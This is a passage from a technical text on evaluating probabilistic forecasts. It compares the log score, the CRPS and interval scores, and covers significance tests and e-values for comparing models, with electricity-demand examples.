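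Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods for forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm, using 5,136 forecasts. A regime-switching model that used data from nearby weather towers had the best CRPS in every month and the narrowest 90% intervals, which averaged 5.31 metres per second. But its coverage, 88.4%, was the furthest from 90%. An autoregressive model came closest, at 90.4%, with intervals that averaged 6.55 metres per second. Its 50% intervals covered 55.6%, so good coverage at 90% did not mean that its whole distribution was calibrated.

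### What plugging in does to an interval

For the normal distribution, the shortfall in coverage from ignoring parameter uncertainty has an exact formula. Let $\bar y$ and $s$ be the maximum-likelihood estimates of the mean and standard deviation from $n$ independent outcomes, so $s^2$ has divisor $n$. The plug-in 95% interval is $\bar y\pm1.96\,s$.

The error $Y-\bar y$ in forecasting a new outcome has variance $\sigma^2(1+1/n)$. The unbiased estimate of $\sigma^2$ is $ns^2/(n-1)$. Dividing the error by its estimated standard deviation gives

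$$T=\frac{Y-\bar y}{s\sqrt{(n+1)/(n-1)}},$$

which has a Student-t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. The new outcome is inside the plug-in interval when $|Y-\bar y|\le1.96\,s$, so the coverage is

$$\Pr\left(|T|\le1.96\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n+1}}\right).$$

For $n=10$ the limit is 1.773, and a t variable with nine degrees of freedom falls within it 89.0% of the time. The interval therefore misses 11% of outcomes instead of 5%. Using the unbiased variance raises the coverage only to 90.6%.

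The corrected interval replaces 1.96 with the 97.5% quantile of the t distribution multiplied by $\sqrt{(n+1)/(n-1)}$. For ten outcomes, this is 2.262 × 1.106 = 2.50, which makes the interval 28% wider. The corrected interval is the central 95% interval of the Student-t predictive density.

| Outcomes used in the fit | Coverage of the plug-in 95% interval | Multiple of $s$ needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
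| 5 | 81.5% | 3.40 |
| 10 | 89.0% | 2.50 |
| 20 | 92.2% | 2.20 |
| 50 | 93.9% | 2.05 |

These figures are averages over many possible training samples. A fixed-fit evaluation uses only one, so its coverage depends on that sample no matter how many outcomes the analyst tests. For example, the town's five-day fit gives a 95% interval of 88 to 116, which covers 83% of days.

In *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (Tian, Nordman and Meeker, 2020), the coverage error of plug-in intervals is of order $1/n$ under regularity conditions, which matches the table. When no exact correction exists, Tian and colleagues describe a bootstrap method due to Beran:

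1. Simulate a new training sample from the fitted model and refit the model to it.
2. Simulate a future outcome from the original fit and calculate its transform under the refitted model.
3. Repeat many times, and find the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the transforms.
4. Use those two values as the probability levels for the interval from the original fit.

In the normal example with ten outcomes, the levels are about 0.6% and 99.4%, which gives the same interval as the t distribution. In general, Beran's method reduces the coverage error to order $1/n^2$.

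### The direction of an error in spread

A total log score does not show whether a model's forecasts are too narrow or too wide. If daily demand is normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, forecasts with the right mean and standard deviations of 6.2 and 20 both have an expected log score of −4.04 nats a day. Interval coverage distinguishes them, because the 90% intervals from the narrower forecast cover only 69% of outcomes, while those from the wider forecast cover 99.9%.

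The shape of the transform histogram gives more detail. If forecasts are too narrow, too many outcomes fall in their tails and the histogram is U-shaped. Forecasts that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and forecasts with a constant bias produce a slope.

A U shape can mislead because, as Hamill warns, it may come from a bias that changes with conditions. Suppose the utility's forecasts have the right standard deviation of 10, but their means are 10 too high on half the days and 10 too low on the others. The 90% intervals cover only 74% of outcomes, as if the forecasts were too narrow. Increasing the standard deviation to 14.1 raises the coverage to 91%, but the forecasts still score 0.35 nats a day below the true distribution. If the utility can tell which days have which bias, correcting the means works better.

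Counting the misses on each side separately also helps. When true demand has mean 100 and standard deviation 10, a forecast with mean 90 and standard deviation 13.9 has 90% intervals that cover 90% of outcomes. But in nearly all the misses, demand is above the interval, on days when the utility runs short of power.

### Scoring width and misses together

The interval score combines the width of an interval with a penalty for misses. For a central interval $[a,b]$ with stated coverage $1-\alpha$, it is

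$$(b-a)+\frac2\alpha(a-y)\,\mathbf 1\{y<a\}+\frac2\alpha(y-b)\,\mathbf 1\{y>b\},$$

and lower is better. For a 90% interval, each megawatt-hour by which demand falls outside costs as much as 20 megawatt-hours of width. The interval 84 to 116 scores 32 if demand is 110. If demand is 120, the score is 32 + 20 × 4 = 112.

The factor $2/\alpha$ makes the score proper. Raising the upper end $b$ by a small amount adds that amount to the width. It also reduces the penalty by $2/\alpha$ times that amount whenever the outcome is above $b$. The expected gain and loss balance when

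$$1=\frac2\alpha\Pr(Y>b),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Pr(Y>b)=\frac\alpha2 .$$

The same argument applies to the lower end. A forecaster therefore does best, on average, by reporting the quantiles she believes. For the town, the weather model's 90% intervals have an expected score of 20.7, compared with 41.3 for the constant interval, even though the weather model covers only 88%. The forecaster who reports the whole number line gets an infinite penalty.

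Gneiting and Raftery tested the score on 100,000 forecasts of a simulated series whose variance depends on its latest value. They compared three kinds of 95% interval.

| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiles of the true distribution given the latest value | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Constant interval from the long-run distribution | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
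| Interval designed for the smallest average width | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The third method reduces average interval width by lowering coverage in the most uncertain periods. When the standard deviation of the next value reaches 7.36, the method's interval shrinks to a single point. Slightly wider intervals in calm periods make up for the lost coverage, since extra coverage there adds little width. An analyst who looked only at coverage and average width would choose this method, but it comes second on the interval score.

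*Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) shows that the interval score is essentially the only choice for central intervals if the score must treat both sides alike and stay the same when the interval and the outcome shift together. Unlike the log score, the interval score needs no density and is in the units of the outcome. But it assesses only two quantiles, and differences between models' interval scores are not log-likelihood ratios.

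### Coverage as a constraint

Some users need a guaranteed level of coverage and want the narrowest intervals that provide it. When outcomes are skewed, the narrowest intervals are not the central ones. If the length of a power cut is exponentially distributed with a mean of 60 minutes, the central 90% interval runs from 3 to 180 minutes, while the interval from 0 to 138 minutes has the same coverage and is 39 minutes shorter.

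Brehmer and Gneiting prove that, for the kinds of distribution that matter in practice, no score computed from the interval and the outcome has its best expected value exactly at the shortest interval with the required coverage. *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals* (2019) contains a similar negative result. A scoring rule therefore cannot reward forecasters for reporting that interval, and an analyst who wants to select on width has to check coverage separately.

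Li and Zhu (2026), in *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection*, propose a way to choose among conformal methods, which set the size of their intervals from past forecast errors, subject to a coverage requirement. They object to a single score that combines width and misses, because it can favour a method that covers too little. They also object to testing each method's coverage and then choosing the one with the narrowest intervals among those that pass, because a method with poor coverage may pass when there is too little data to reject it.

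The procedure calculates confidence limits for each method's excess miss rate, which is its average probability of a miss minus the permitted rate. It rejects a method if the lower limit is above zero and certifies it if the upper limit is zero or below. The shortlist contains every unrejected method whose intervals are, on average, no wider than those of the narrowest certified method. With a chosen probability, such as 90%, the narrowest method that truly meets the constraint is on the shortlist every time the analyst checks, however often that is. The shortlist may also include methods that do not meet the constraint.

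The procedure needs a lot of data. In simulations with a confidence level of 90%, the limits were still about 1.9 percentage points either side of the estimate after 2,250 outcomes. The procedure almost never certifies a method whose true miss rate equals the permitted rate, and did so in only one of 1,000 simulated records of 3,000 outcomes each. Li and Zhu therefore let the analyst set a tolerance in advance, for example by accepting a 6% miss rate from 95% intervals.

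Average coverage remains a weak constraint, because the method that shrinks its interval to a point in uncertain periods satisfies it. Li and Zhu's procedure can set separate limits for conditions known when the forecast is made, such as high volatility, which would help to exclude that method. Each condition then has fewer outcomes, so certification takes longer.

A strict limit can also exclude a good model over an easily corrected fault. The utility's weather model fails a 90% requirement because it covers only 88% of outcomes. Widening its intervals by 6% would raise coverage to 90%, and they would still be half as wide as the constant interval. The utility should estimate that adjustment from earlier data and test the adjusted intervals on new outcomes.

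## Comparison with the CRPS

The CRPS assesses a whole forecast distribution, as the log score does, but it also depends on how far the forecast's probability lies from the outcome. If $F$ is the forecast's cumulative distribution function, then

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\big)^2dx .$$

For each threshold $x$, the forecast gives a probability $F(x)$ that demand will be at most $x$. The integrand is the squared difference between $F(x)$ and the outcome, which is 1 if demand was at most $x$ and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score for a yes-or-no event, so, as Lindgren notes, the CRPS is the Brier score integrated over all thresholds.

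An equivalent formula uses two independent draws from the forecast, $X$ and $X'$:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'| .$$

The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. Used alone as a score, it would be improper, because a forecaster could minimize its expected value by putting all the probability on her median. The second term offsets the penalty that the first would otherwise impose on her for reporting her actual uncertainty.

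The formulas agree because the distance between two numbers is the length of the interval of thresholds that separate them. At threshold $x$, the first term therefore contributes $F(1-I)+(1-F)I$, where $I$ is the indicator at $x$, and the second contributes $F(1-F)$. Their difference is $(F-I)^2$, because $I^2=I$.

For a normal forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, let $z=(y-\mu)/\sigma$. Both averages then have exact values, which give

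$$\text{CRPS}=\sigma\left[z\big(2\Phi(z)-1\big)+2\phi(z)-\frac1{\sqrt\pi}\right],$$

where $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the standard normal distribution function and density. Suppose demand is 110. The forecast with mean 100 and standard deviation 10 has a CRPS of 6.0 megawatt-hours, and the one with standard deviation 20 has 6.6. If demand is 130, they have 24.4 and 19.9.

The CRPS is in the units of the outcome. For a point forecast, its second term is zero and it equals the absolute error, so a forecast of 100 scores 10 when demand is 110. An analyst can therefore use the CRPS, but not the log score, to compare an expert's single number with a full distribution.

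### Why the true distribution has the lowest expected CRPS

Suppose the outcome has distribution function $G$. At each threshold, the indicator has mean $G(x)$ and variance $G(x)(1-G(x))$. The expected CRPS is therefore

$$\int\big(F(x)-G(x)\big)^2dx+\int G(x)\big(1-G(x)\big)dx .$$

The second integral is the same for every forecaster, and the first is zero only if $F=G$. So the CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, where both integrals are finite.

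The CRPS can also be interpreted in terms of costs. Suppose a utility buys power in advance, and each unit of shortage costs $p$ while each unit of surplus costs $1-p$. It minimizes its expected cost by buying the quantile of demand at level $p$, and the resulting cost is called the quantile score. The CRPS is twice the average of these scores over all levels $p$ from 0 to 1 (*Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*, 2026). It is therefore a reasonable summary when many buyers with different costs rely on the same forecast. A buyer who knows her own costs can use the quantile score for her $p$.

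### A narrow forecast against a wide one

Both the log score and the CRPS rank the true distribution first on average. They can still rank two wrong forecasts differently, and more data will not remove the difference. Waghmare and Ziegel say that this is unavoidable, so the analyst has to choose a score that suits the application.

Suppose the outcome is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two forecasters both have the right mean, but one uses a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other uses 2. For a standard deviation of $s$, the expected losses relative to the true distribution are

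$$\text{log score: }\ \ln s+\frac1{2s^2}-\frac12,\qquad \text{CRPS: }\ \frac{\sqrt{2(1+s^2)}-1-s}{\sqrt\pi}.$$

| Criterion | Narrow forecast ($s=0.5$) | Wide forecast ($s=2$) | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected log score lost (nats) | 0.81 | 0.32 | Wide |
| Expected CRPS added | 0.046 | 0.092 | Narrow |
| Expected MSPE | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 59% | 99.9% | Wide, if closeness to 90% decides |

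Both forecasts have the same MSPE because they have the same mean. Coverage shows that one is too narrow and the other too wide, but comparing the gaps of 31 and 10 percentage points is not a proper way to rank them. The narrow forecast has a slightly better interval score for the same 90% intervals, at 6.3 against 6.6.

The log score and the CRPS rank the two forecasts the same way on most individual days. The narrow forecast has the better log score when the outcome is within 0.86 of the mean (61% of days) and the better CRPS when it is within 0.89 (63%). The overall rankings differ because of the size of the gains and losses. Under the log score, the narrow forecast can lead by at most 1.39 nats on one day but can trail by any amount. Under the CRPS, it can lead by at most 0.35 and trail by at most 0.85.

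The expected loss from extreme overconfidence is therefore bounded under the CRPS. It approaches 0.23 as $s$ shrinks to zero, while the expected log score falls to minus infinity. A forecaster who claims to be certain that the outcome will be 0 even has a better expected CRPS than one who issues a normal forecast with a standard deviation of 3. A standard deviation of 0.5 is as bad as one of 1.66 under the CRPS, and as bad as one of 3.55 under the log score. If a wide forecast has a standard deviation between 1.66 and 3.55, the forecast with 0.5 is therefore better under the CRPS and the wide one is better under the log score.

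Which forecast is more useful depends on the cost of rare shortages. If a shortage costs nine times as much as a surplus, a buyer who buys the 90th percentile of her forecast pays on average 2.2 times the surplus cost with the narrow forecast and 2.6 times with the wide one. If a shortage costs 99 times as much, she buys the 99th percentile and pays on average 7.2 times the surplus cost with the narrow forecast and 4.7 times with the wide one.

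### How general the pattern is

The wide forecast's expected CRPS loss is exactly twice the narrow one's. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove a general version of this result. The integral of $(F-G)^2$ stays the same if the forecast and the truth are swapped, so forecasting a standard deviation of 2 when the truth is 1 gives the same loss as forecasting 1 when the truth is 2. Doubling the unit of measurement turns the second case into a forecast of 0.5 when the truth is 1, and halves the loss. The same argument works for any shape of distribution and any factor, so overstating the scale by a given factor always gives a larger loss than understating it by that factor.

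No such rule holds for the log score. It penalizes overstating the scale less than understating it by the same factor for normal, exponential and Laplace distributions, but more for the inverse gamma, and it penalizes both errors equally for the Cauchy. It also penalizes overestimating a Poisson mean more than underestimating it by the same factor. If a hospital averages four admissions a day, a Poisson forecast with mean 8 loses 1.23 nats on average, and one with mean 2 loses 0.77.

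In forecasts of Covid-19 deaths and of retail sales, Buchweitz and colleagues found, as expected, that forecasters who issued relatively wide distributions generally ranked at least as high under log loss as under the CRPS. Those who issued relatively narrow distributions generally ranked at least as high under the CRPS as under log loss. Among ten leading Covid-19 forecasters, an ensemble ranked first under both scores, but the forecaster ranked sixth under log loss was second under the CRPS.

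### Sensitivity to outliers

The two scores penalize a normal forecast very differently when it misses badly. The table shows the penalties for a forecast with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The log score is negated so that lower is better in both columns.

| Outcome | Log loss (nats) | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 13.42 | 4.44 |
| 10 | 50.92 | 9.44 |

For a standard normal forecast and an outcome $y$, the log loss is $y^2/2+0.92$, so it grows with the square of the forecast error. For large errors the CRPS is close to $|y|-0.56$, so it grows linearly.

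The effect on a comparison can be even larger. If the outcome is 5, the wide forecast beats the narrow one by 45 nats, which cancels the narrow forecast's gains from 33 days on which the outcome was exactly 0. Under the CRPS, the wide forecast wins by 0.84, which cancels the narrow forecast's gains from only 2.4 such days. One recording error could therefore decide a year's comparison under the log score but would matter little under the CRPS.

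This contrast depends on the shape of the forecast. Bolin and Wallin (2019) point out in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* that both penalties grow linearly for a Laplace forecast. They call a score robust only if its penalty stays bounded, and neither score meets that standard. With a Student-t forecast, the log loss grows only with the logarithm of the miss, more slowly than the CRPS. For four degrees of freedom and an outcome of 10, the log loss is 9.1 nats, compared with 50.9 for the normal forecast. A forecaster who expects outliers can therefore limit her log loss by issuing a forecast with heavier tails.

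An outlier can also decide a comparison under both scores. In one of Bolin and Wallin's examples, models A and B each forecast two quantities. For the first, both forecasts have mean 0, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for A and 0.1 for B, and the outcome is 0. For the second, A's forecast has mean 5 and standard deviation 0.8, B's has mean 4.9 and standard deviation 0.85, and the outcome is 0.5. Both scores favour B, although A was much more precise about the first quantity and the two were about equally wrong about the second. Under the log score, B leads by only 0.06 nats in total.

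### Near misses and neglected possibilities

The case for the CRPS is strongest when a near miss is almost as good as an exact forecast. Suppose two forecasts both give a 10% chance that electricity demand will be 110 megawatt-hours, and demand is 110. One puts the other 90% on 111 and the other puts it on 150. Their log scores are equal, but their CRPS values are 0.81 and 32.4 megawatt-hours. The first is much lower because 111 is close to 110, and a utility that had prepared for 111 would hardly have noticed the error.

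Opponents of the CRPS can reply that a forecaster who gave almost no probability to what happened should receive a much worse score. Suppose demand is usually 100 but occasionally surges to 150. Forecaster A gives a surge a probability of 1% every day, and B gives it 0.01%. In 1,000 days there are five surges. Under B's forecasts, the probability of five or more was about 1 in 13 million. Yet B has the slightly better total CRPS, 249.95 against 250.00. A's total log score is better by 13.1 nats, a likelihood ratio of about 500,000.

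B does well on the CRPS because squared differences between small probabilities are tiny. A scores 0.005 worse than B on each of the 995 ordinary days, and less than 1 better on each surge day. Giving more weight to high thresholds, a common modification of the CRPS, would not help, because the Brier comparison is the same at every threshold between 100 and 150. If surges cause blackouts, the log score better shows which forecaster understood the risk.

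The sharpest disagreement is about outcomes to which a forecast gave zero density, where the log loss is infinite. According to Buchweitz and colleagues, supporters such as Benedetti argue that the threat of an infinite loss makes forecasters assess every possibility carefully, while critics such as Selten object that it forces forecasters to choose very small probabilities, often arbitrarily. The objection is reasonable when the zero comes from a formula chosen for convenience, as with the crop-yield models that assumed a maximum yield. But an insurer would want to know that a model had given zero density to a harvest that occurred.

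Krüger and colleagues call the choice between locality and sensitivity to distance ultimately subjective, but the purpose of the forecast can often narrow it. The CRPS is more suitable when losses grow in proportion to the error, and the log score is more suitable when the user needs reliable probabilities of rare events. Even the log score has limits in the tails. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a result that, under weak conditions on a proper score, two distributions can have almost the same expected score but very different tails.

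### Averages over series with different scales

Multiplying every outcome and forecast by ten multiplies the CRPS by ten but leaves differences in log score unchanged. This matters when an analyst averages over series with different scales.

Suppose the utility serves a town, where daily demand has a standard deviation of 10, and a city, where the standard deviation is 100. Model A forecasts the correct distribution for the town but gives the city a standard deviation of 150. Model B forecasts the correct distribution for the city but gives the town a standard deviation of 20.

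| Expected loss per day, both places together | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS (megawatt-hours) | 2.79 | 0.92 |
| Log score (nats) | 0.13 | 0.32 |

B has the better CRPS because the city's errors are larger in megawatt-hours, but A has the better log score because its relative error is smaller. If the utility pays for errors by the megawatt-hour, the CRPS weighting is appropriate. Bolin and Wallin give a similar example with disease counts, where weighting every county equally would give people in small counties too much influence. But if the aim is to find the model that best describes both places, the CRPS gives the town too little weight. The same problem arises within a single series whose volatility changes.

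Bolin and Wallin simulated 500 such series, each with 600 outcomes, and compared the correct model with two that misstated the size of the noise. The CRPS identified the correct model considerably less often than the log score. Their remedy is the scaled CRPS, which as a penalty is

$$\frac{E|X-y|}{E|X-X'|}+\frac12\ln E|X-X'| .$$

The first term measures the forecast error relative to the forecast's own spread, and the second penalizes spread. This score needs no density and is also proper. In the simulation it performed almost identically to the log score. It also reverses the CRPS's ranking of the narrow and wide forecasts, with expected losses of 0.23 for the narrow forecast and 0.14 for the wide one.

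*Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) raises the same concern about extreme rainfall, where pooling locations can lead to wrong conclusions. *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* recommends scaling the scores before averaging over many series. The analyst should set each scale from earlier data. Bolin and Wallin warn that skill scores, which divide by a reference method's score on the same outcomes, are generally improper.

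Averages can also depend heavily on a few days within one series, because the daily scores are skewed. *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* gives a skewness of 1.9 for the daily CRPS and 2.8 for the daily log loss when a standard normal forecast is correct. The average log loss is therefore more sensitive to rare large values.

### Scores from simulated draws

Many models can simulate outcomes but have no formula for their density. The CRPS then needs only the simulated values $X_1,\dots,X_m$:

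$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m|X_i-y|-\frac1{2m^2}\sum_{i=1}^m\sum_{j=1}^m|X_i-X_j| .$$

Suppose four draws are 90, 100, 105 and 115 megawatt-hours, and demand is 110. The average distance to the outcome is 10 and the second term is 5, so the CRPS is 10 − 5 = 5 megawatt-hours. For thousands of draws, Krüger and colleagues give an equivalent formula that sorts the draws instead of comparing every pair.

This score treats the four draws themselves as the forecast. To estimate the score of the distribution they were drawn from, the analyst should replace $m^2$ with $m(m-1)$, because the double sum includes each draw's zero distance from itself. The estimate is then 3.3. The correction matters for weather ensembles with 10 or 50 members but is negligible for 10,000 draws.

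To compute the log score from a forecast's draws, analysts often estimate the density by placing a small normal curve on each draw and averaging the curves. This works badly in the tails. Suppose we have 1,000 draws from a standard normal forecast and the outcome is 5. The true log loss is 13.4 nats, but with a common rule for the width of the curves, the estimate is about 29 if the largest draw is 3.2 and about 20 if it is 3.6. The estimated CRPS would usually be within 0.1 of its true value, 4.4.

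If the model has a density formula, averaging it over parameter draws works far better than smoothing simulated outcomes. In simulations by Krüger and colleagues, 50 parameter draws gave a more accurate approximation under the log score than smoothing 20,000 simulated outcomes. Under the CRPS, 150 draws were enough. They found a similar advantage in 74 quarterly forecasts of US economic growth.

*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), a contest to forecast deaths in armed conflict, uses the log score as a secondary measure alongside the CRPS. The organizers wanted to score the probability a forecast gave to the observed number of deaths as well as the forecast's distance from that number. They warn that smoothing draws is particularly unstable for data like theirs, in which many counts are zero.

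### The cost of estimated parameters

The CRPS also gets worse when a forecaster has to estimate parameters. Suppose outcomes are normal with variance 1 and the forecaster plugs in the average of $n$ earlier outcomes as the mean. If the estimate misses the true mean by $e$, the expected CRPS rises by about $e^2/(2\sqrt\pi)$. The average of $e^2$ is $1/n$, so the expected cost is

$$\frac1{2\sqrt\pi\,n}\approx\frac{0.28}{n},$$

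compared with $0.5/n$ nats for the log score. In the earlier example with 10 training outcomes and 90 scored ones, refitting before every forecast adds 0.66 to the total CRPS, and a fixed fit adds 2.5. The corresponding losses in log score are 1.17 and 4.5 nats.

The CRPS penalizes estimating the mean less than the log score does, but it reduces the penalty for a wrong fixed mean in the same proportion, so it does not favor the extra parameter any more than the log score does. If the true mean is 0.2, a model that estimates the mean starts to forecast better than one that assumes 0 after about 25 outcomes under either score.

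In large samples, estimating the standard deviation adds $0.5/n$ nats to the log loss, as much as estimating the mean, but only about $0.07/n$ to the CRPS. Relative to errors in the mean, errors in spread therefore have a quarter of the weight in the CRPS that they have in the log score.

For the same reason, allowing for parameter uncertainty improves the CRPS less than the log score. After a single outcome, replacing the plug-in forecast with the flat-prior Bayesian one reduces the expected loss in log score by 31% but the expected CRPS loss by only 8%. The CRPS also avoids the infinite losses that can ruin a refitted log score at the start of a record. When the rain model gives rain a 0% chance and it rains, the CRPS penalty is 1.

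The prequential CRPS can show which forecasts were closer to the outcomes, but the size of the lead alone does not indicate how strong the evidence is. A total CRPS is not a log-likelihood, so a lead of 5 megawatt-hours does not correspond to any likelihood ratio or gambler's profit.

### What macroeconomic forecasters choose

Macroeconomic forecasters often report both scores, as Ferreira, Mumtaz and Skoblar do in *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (2025). Their model lets the skewness of economic shocks change over time and affect output and inflation, so they are particularly interested in extreme outcomes and give the tails extra weight. For a US price index, their model's weighted CRPS was 8–18% lower than that of a model without skewness, while its RMSE was only 2–4% lower.

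Weighting is easier to justify for the CRPS than for the log score because, as Buchweitz and colleagues note, the CRPS stays proper under simple weighting schemes and the log score does not. If an analyst counts log scores only when the outcome falls in the tails, a forecaster can improve her expected score by moving probability from the centre to the tails, even if she doesn't believe extreme outcomes are that likely.

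Ferreira and colleagues' results for US output show how much a few extreme quarters can affect a total log score. Over the five quarters of the Covid-19 period, the full model gained 1,108 in cumulative log score, or about 222 a quarter, over a version in which volatility and skewness do not affect output. A gain that large can outweigh decades of ordinary ones. Over the whole evaluation, the two models' RMSEs for output differed by less than 2% at every horizon. The gain in log score may mean that the full model was much better suited to forecasting in a crisis, or only that the other model's forecast densities were far too narrow for a few extreme outcomes.

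## From a difference in score to a choice of model

A model's lead in total log score may not last if it depends on five unusual quarters, so an analyst should check how much of the lead could be due to chance before choosing that model.

### The standard error of a lead

Write the difference between two models' log scores for one outcome as

$$d_t=\ln m_A(y_t)-\ln m_B(y_t).$$

A's total lead is the sum of these differences. The differences usually vary less than the scores, because a surprising day lowers both models' scores. Choi and colleagues therefore recommend analysing the models' scores jointly. Suppose each model's daily score has a standard deviation of 0.71 nats and the two scores have a correlation of 0.91. The difference then has a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. An analyst who treated the scores as independent would calculate 1.0 nats and think she needed eleven times as much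 data.

If the $m$ differences are independent and have standard deviation $s$, the standard error of their mean is $s/\sqrt m$. With a mean lead of 0.02 nats and a standard deviation of 0.3, the expected lead equals two standard errors when

$$m=\left(\frac{2\times0.3}{0.02}\right)^2=900 .$$

After 100 outcomes, the better model has a 25% chance of being behind. Even 900 outcomes may be too few, since the observed lead will be less than two standard errors in half of such records. For an 80% chance that the lead exceeds two standard errors, the analyst needs about 1,800 outcomes.

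Daily differences often resemble their neighbours, for instance when one model does better throughout a heat wave. If $\rho_k$ is the correlation between differences $k$ days apart, the squared standard error in a long record is approximately

$$\frac{s^2}{m}\Big(1+2\sum_{k\ge1}\rho_k\Big).$$

If the correlation between neighbouring days is 0.2 and is multiplied by 0.2 for each further day, the bracket is 1.5 and the analyst needs 1,350 outcomes instead of 900. Daily week-ahead forecasts overlap, so their standard error should allow for correlation over at least six days. If a lead comes mostly from a handful of outcomes, the two-standard-error rule is unreliable even after correcting for correlation, because the normal approximation behind it is poor.

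### Tests of equal accuracy

Diebold and Mariano's 1995 test divides the mean difference in a loss, such as squared error, by a standard error of this kind and compares the ratio with a standard normal distribution. In 2007 Amisano and Giacomini developed a version for density forecasts that uses differences in log score. It lets the analyst weight some outcomes more than others, although this weighting can make the log score improper.

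The normal distribution is the wrong reference when one model contains the other as a special case. If Model A fixes mean demand at its true value and Model B estimates it, the two forecasts become identical as B's estimate improves. The mean difference in score and its standard error both shrink to zero, and their ratio does not approach a normal distribution. B also scores worse on average because of estimation error. *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models* (Costantini and Kunst, 2018) found the uncorrected test extremely conservative in simulations with nested models. A bootstrap, which repeats the test on records simulated from the smaller model, gave better critical values.

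It is not obvious that estimation error should count against a model. Costantini and Kunst give the example of an economist who forecasts investment and considers adding an interest rate to the model. If the interest rate has a tiny effect, the larger model is better when both models use their best parameter values. But the economist has to estimate the effect, and may forecast better by ignoring it. In Costantini and Kunst's account, the Diebold-Mariano null hypothesis concerns the models at their best parameter values. Giacomini and White's 2006 test instead compares forecasting methods as used, with parameters estimated from a limited window of data.

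The two comparisons can give opposite results. In the earlier example with a true mean of 0.2, the model that estimates the mean scores 0.02 nats per outcome better than the model that assumes a mean of 0 when it uses the best parameter values, but 0.03 nats per outcome worse when it uses estimates from a rolling window of ten outcomes.

Giacomini and White also test whether past information predicts which method will do better next. In the version that Costantini and Kunst used, $Z_t$ contains two numbers, the latest difference in loss and that difference multiplied by the previous one. The statistic is

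$$T=n\,\bar Z^{\top}\hat\Omega^{-1}\bar Z,\qquad \hat\Omega=\frac1n\sum_t Z_tZ_t^{\top},$$

where $\bar Z$ is the average of the $Z_t$. Under the null hypothesis, $T$ has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom in large samples. A high value may mean that one method is better overall, or that each method has good and bad spells. In the second case, a user could gain by switching between them.

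The result may depend on the length of the estimation window. Inoue and Rossi (2011), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, show that existing tests may lack the power to detect predictive ability, and propose tests that cover a wide range of windows. Trying several windows and reporting only the most favourable result would also be fitting to the held-out data.

With enough data, a lead can be statistically significant but too small to matter. Choi and colleagues illustrate this by fitting mixtures of normal distributions to the velocities of 4,215 galaxies. As they used more of the data, AIC and BIC chose mixtures with more components. They instead look for the simplest model whose expected log score is within a tolerance $\delta$ of the best model's. To choose $\delta$, they compare it with the best model's advantage over a deliberately uninformative one.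 The utility's weather model, for example, scores 0.69 nats a day better than the long-run distribution of demand. A tolerance of 0.02 nats would give up about 3% of that advantage for a simpler model.

### Monitoring a lead with e-values

An ordinary significance test assumes that the analyst fixed the length of the record in advance. If she checks at ten equally spaced points and stops at the first result significant at 5%, her chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%. A likelihood ratio lets her check after every outcome, but it tests the narrower hypothesis that the rival's distribution is exactly right.

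An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Let $p$ be the rival's density and $q$ the favoured model's. As in the earlier betting scheme, if the rival is true, each day's ratio $q/p$ has an expected value of at most 1, whatever happened on earlier days. The product of these ratios therefore also has an expected value of at most 1, so the product, which is the exponential of the favoured model's prequential lead, is an e-value for the null hypothesis that the rival is true.

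Suppose a gambler starts with £1 and stops as soon as she has £20. Her expected capital when she stops, or when the record ends, is still at most £1. If she had more than a 5% chance of reaching £20, those cases alone would bring her expected capital above £1. Her chance of ever reaching £20 is therefore at most 5%. The general result is Ville's inequality,

$$\Pr\big(\text{the ratio ever reaches }1/\alpha\big)\le\alpha .$$

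In nats, the threshold for $\alpha=0.05$ is ln 20, or 3.0. In *The Safe Logrank Test*, ter Schure, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2020) emphasize that the guarantee holds for any stopping rule that does not use future data, even one the analyst does not know. Researchers can also extend a promising trial, or multiply the e-values of several trials that test the same null hypothesis.

At an average gain of 0.02 nats per outcome, a model needs about 150 outcomes to build a lead of 3 nats, compared with 900 for a lead of two standard errors. The e-value needs less data because it only tests whether the rival is true, not which model is closer to the truth. Suppose outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 and a true mean of 0.1, while one model puts the mean at 0 and the other at 0.2. The models are equally wrong, so the lead is a random walk with no drift and will eventually reach 3 nats in each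 direction. Each result correctly rejects a false model, but neither shows that the other model is better.

### Fitted models and the right to monitor

The guarantee fails if the favoured model's parameters are estimated from the full sample. In the earlier example of two days of weather, the fitted rain model's probabilities for the four possible records add up to 2.5. If the true chance of rain is 50% each day, as in the rival model, the expected value of the ratio is also 2.5, so the ratio is not an e-value.

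Extra parameters make the problem worse. Suppose the rival model is true and has no free parameters, while the favoured model extends it with ten. In large samples, the fitted model's likelihood is then at least 20 times the rival's in 82% of records, even if the analyst checks the result only once. The influenza software's e-values have this fault because they use parameters fitted to the whole outbreak.

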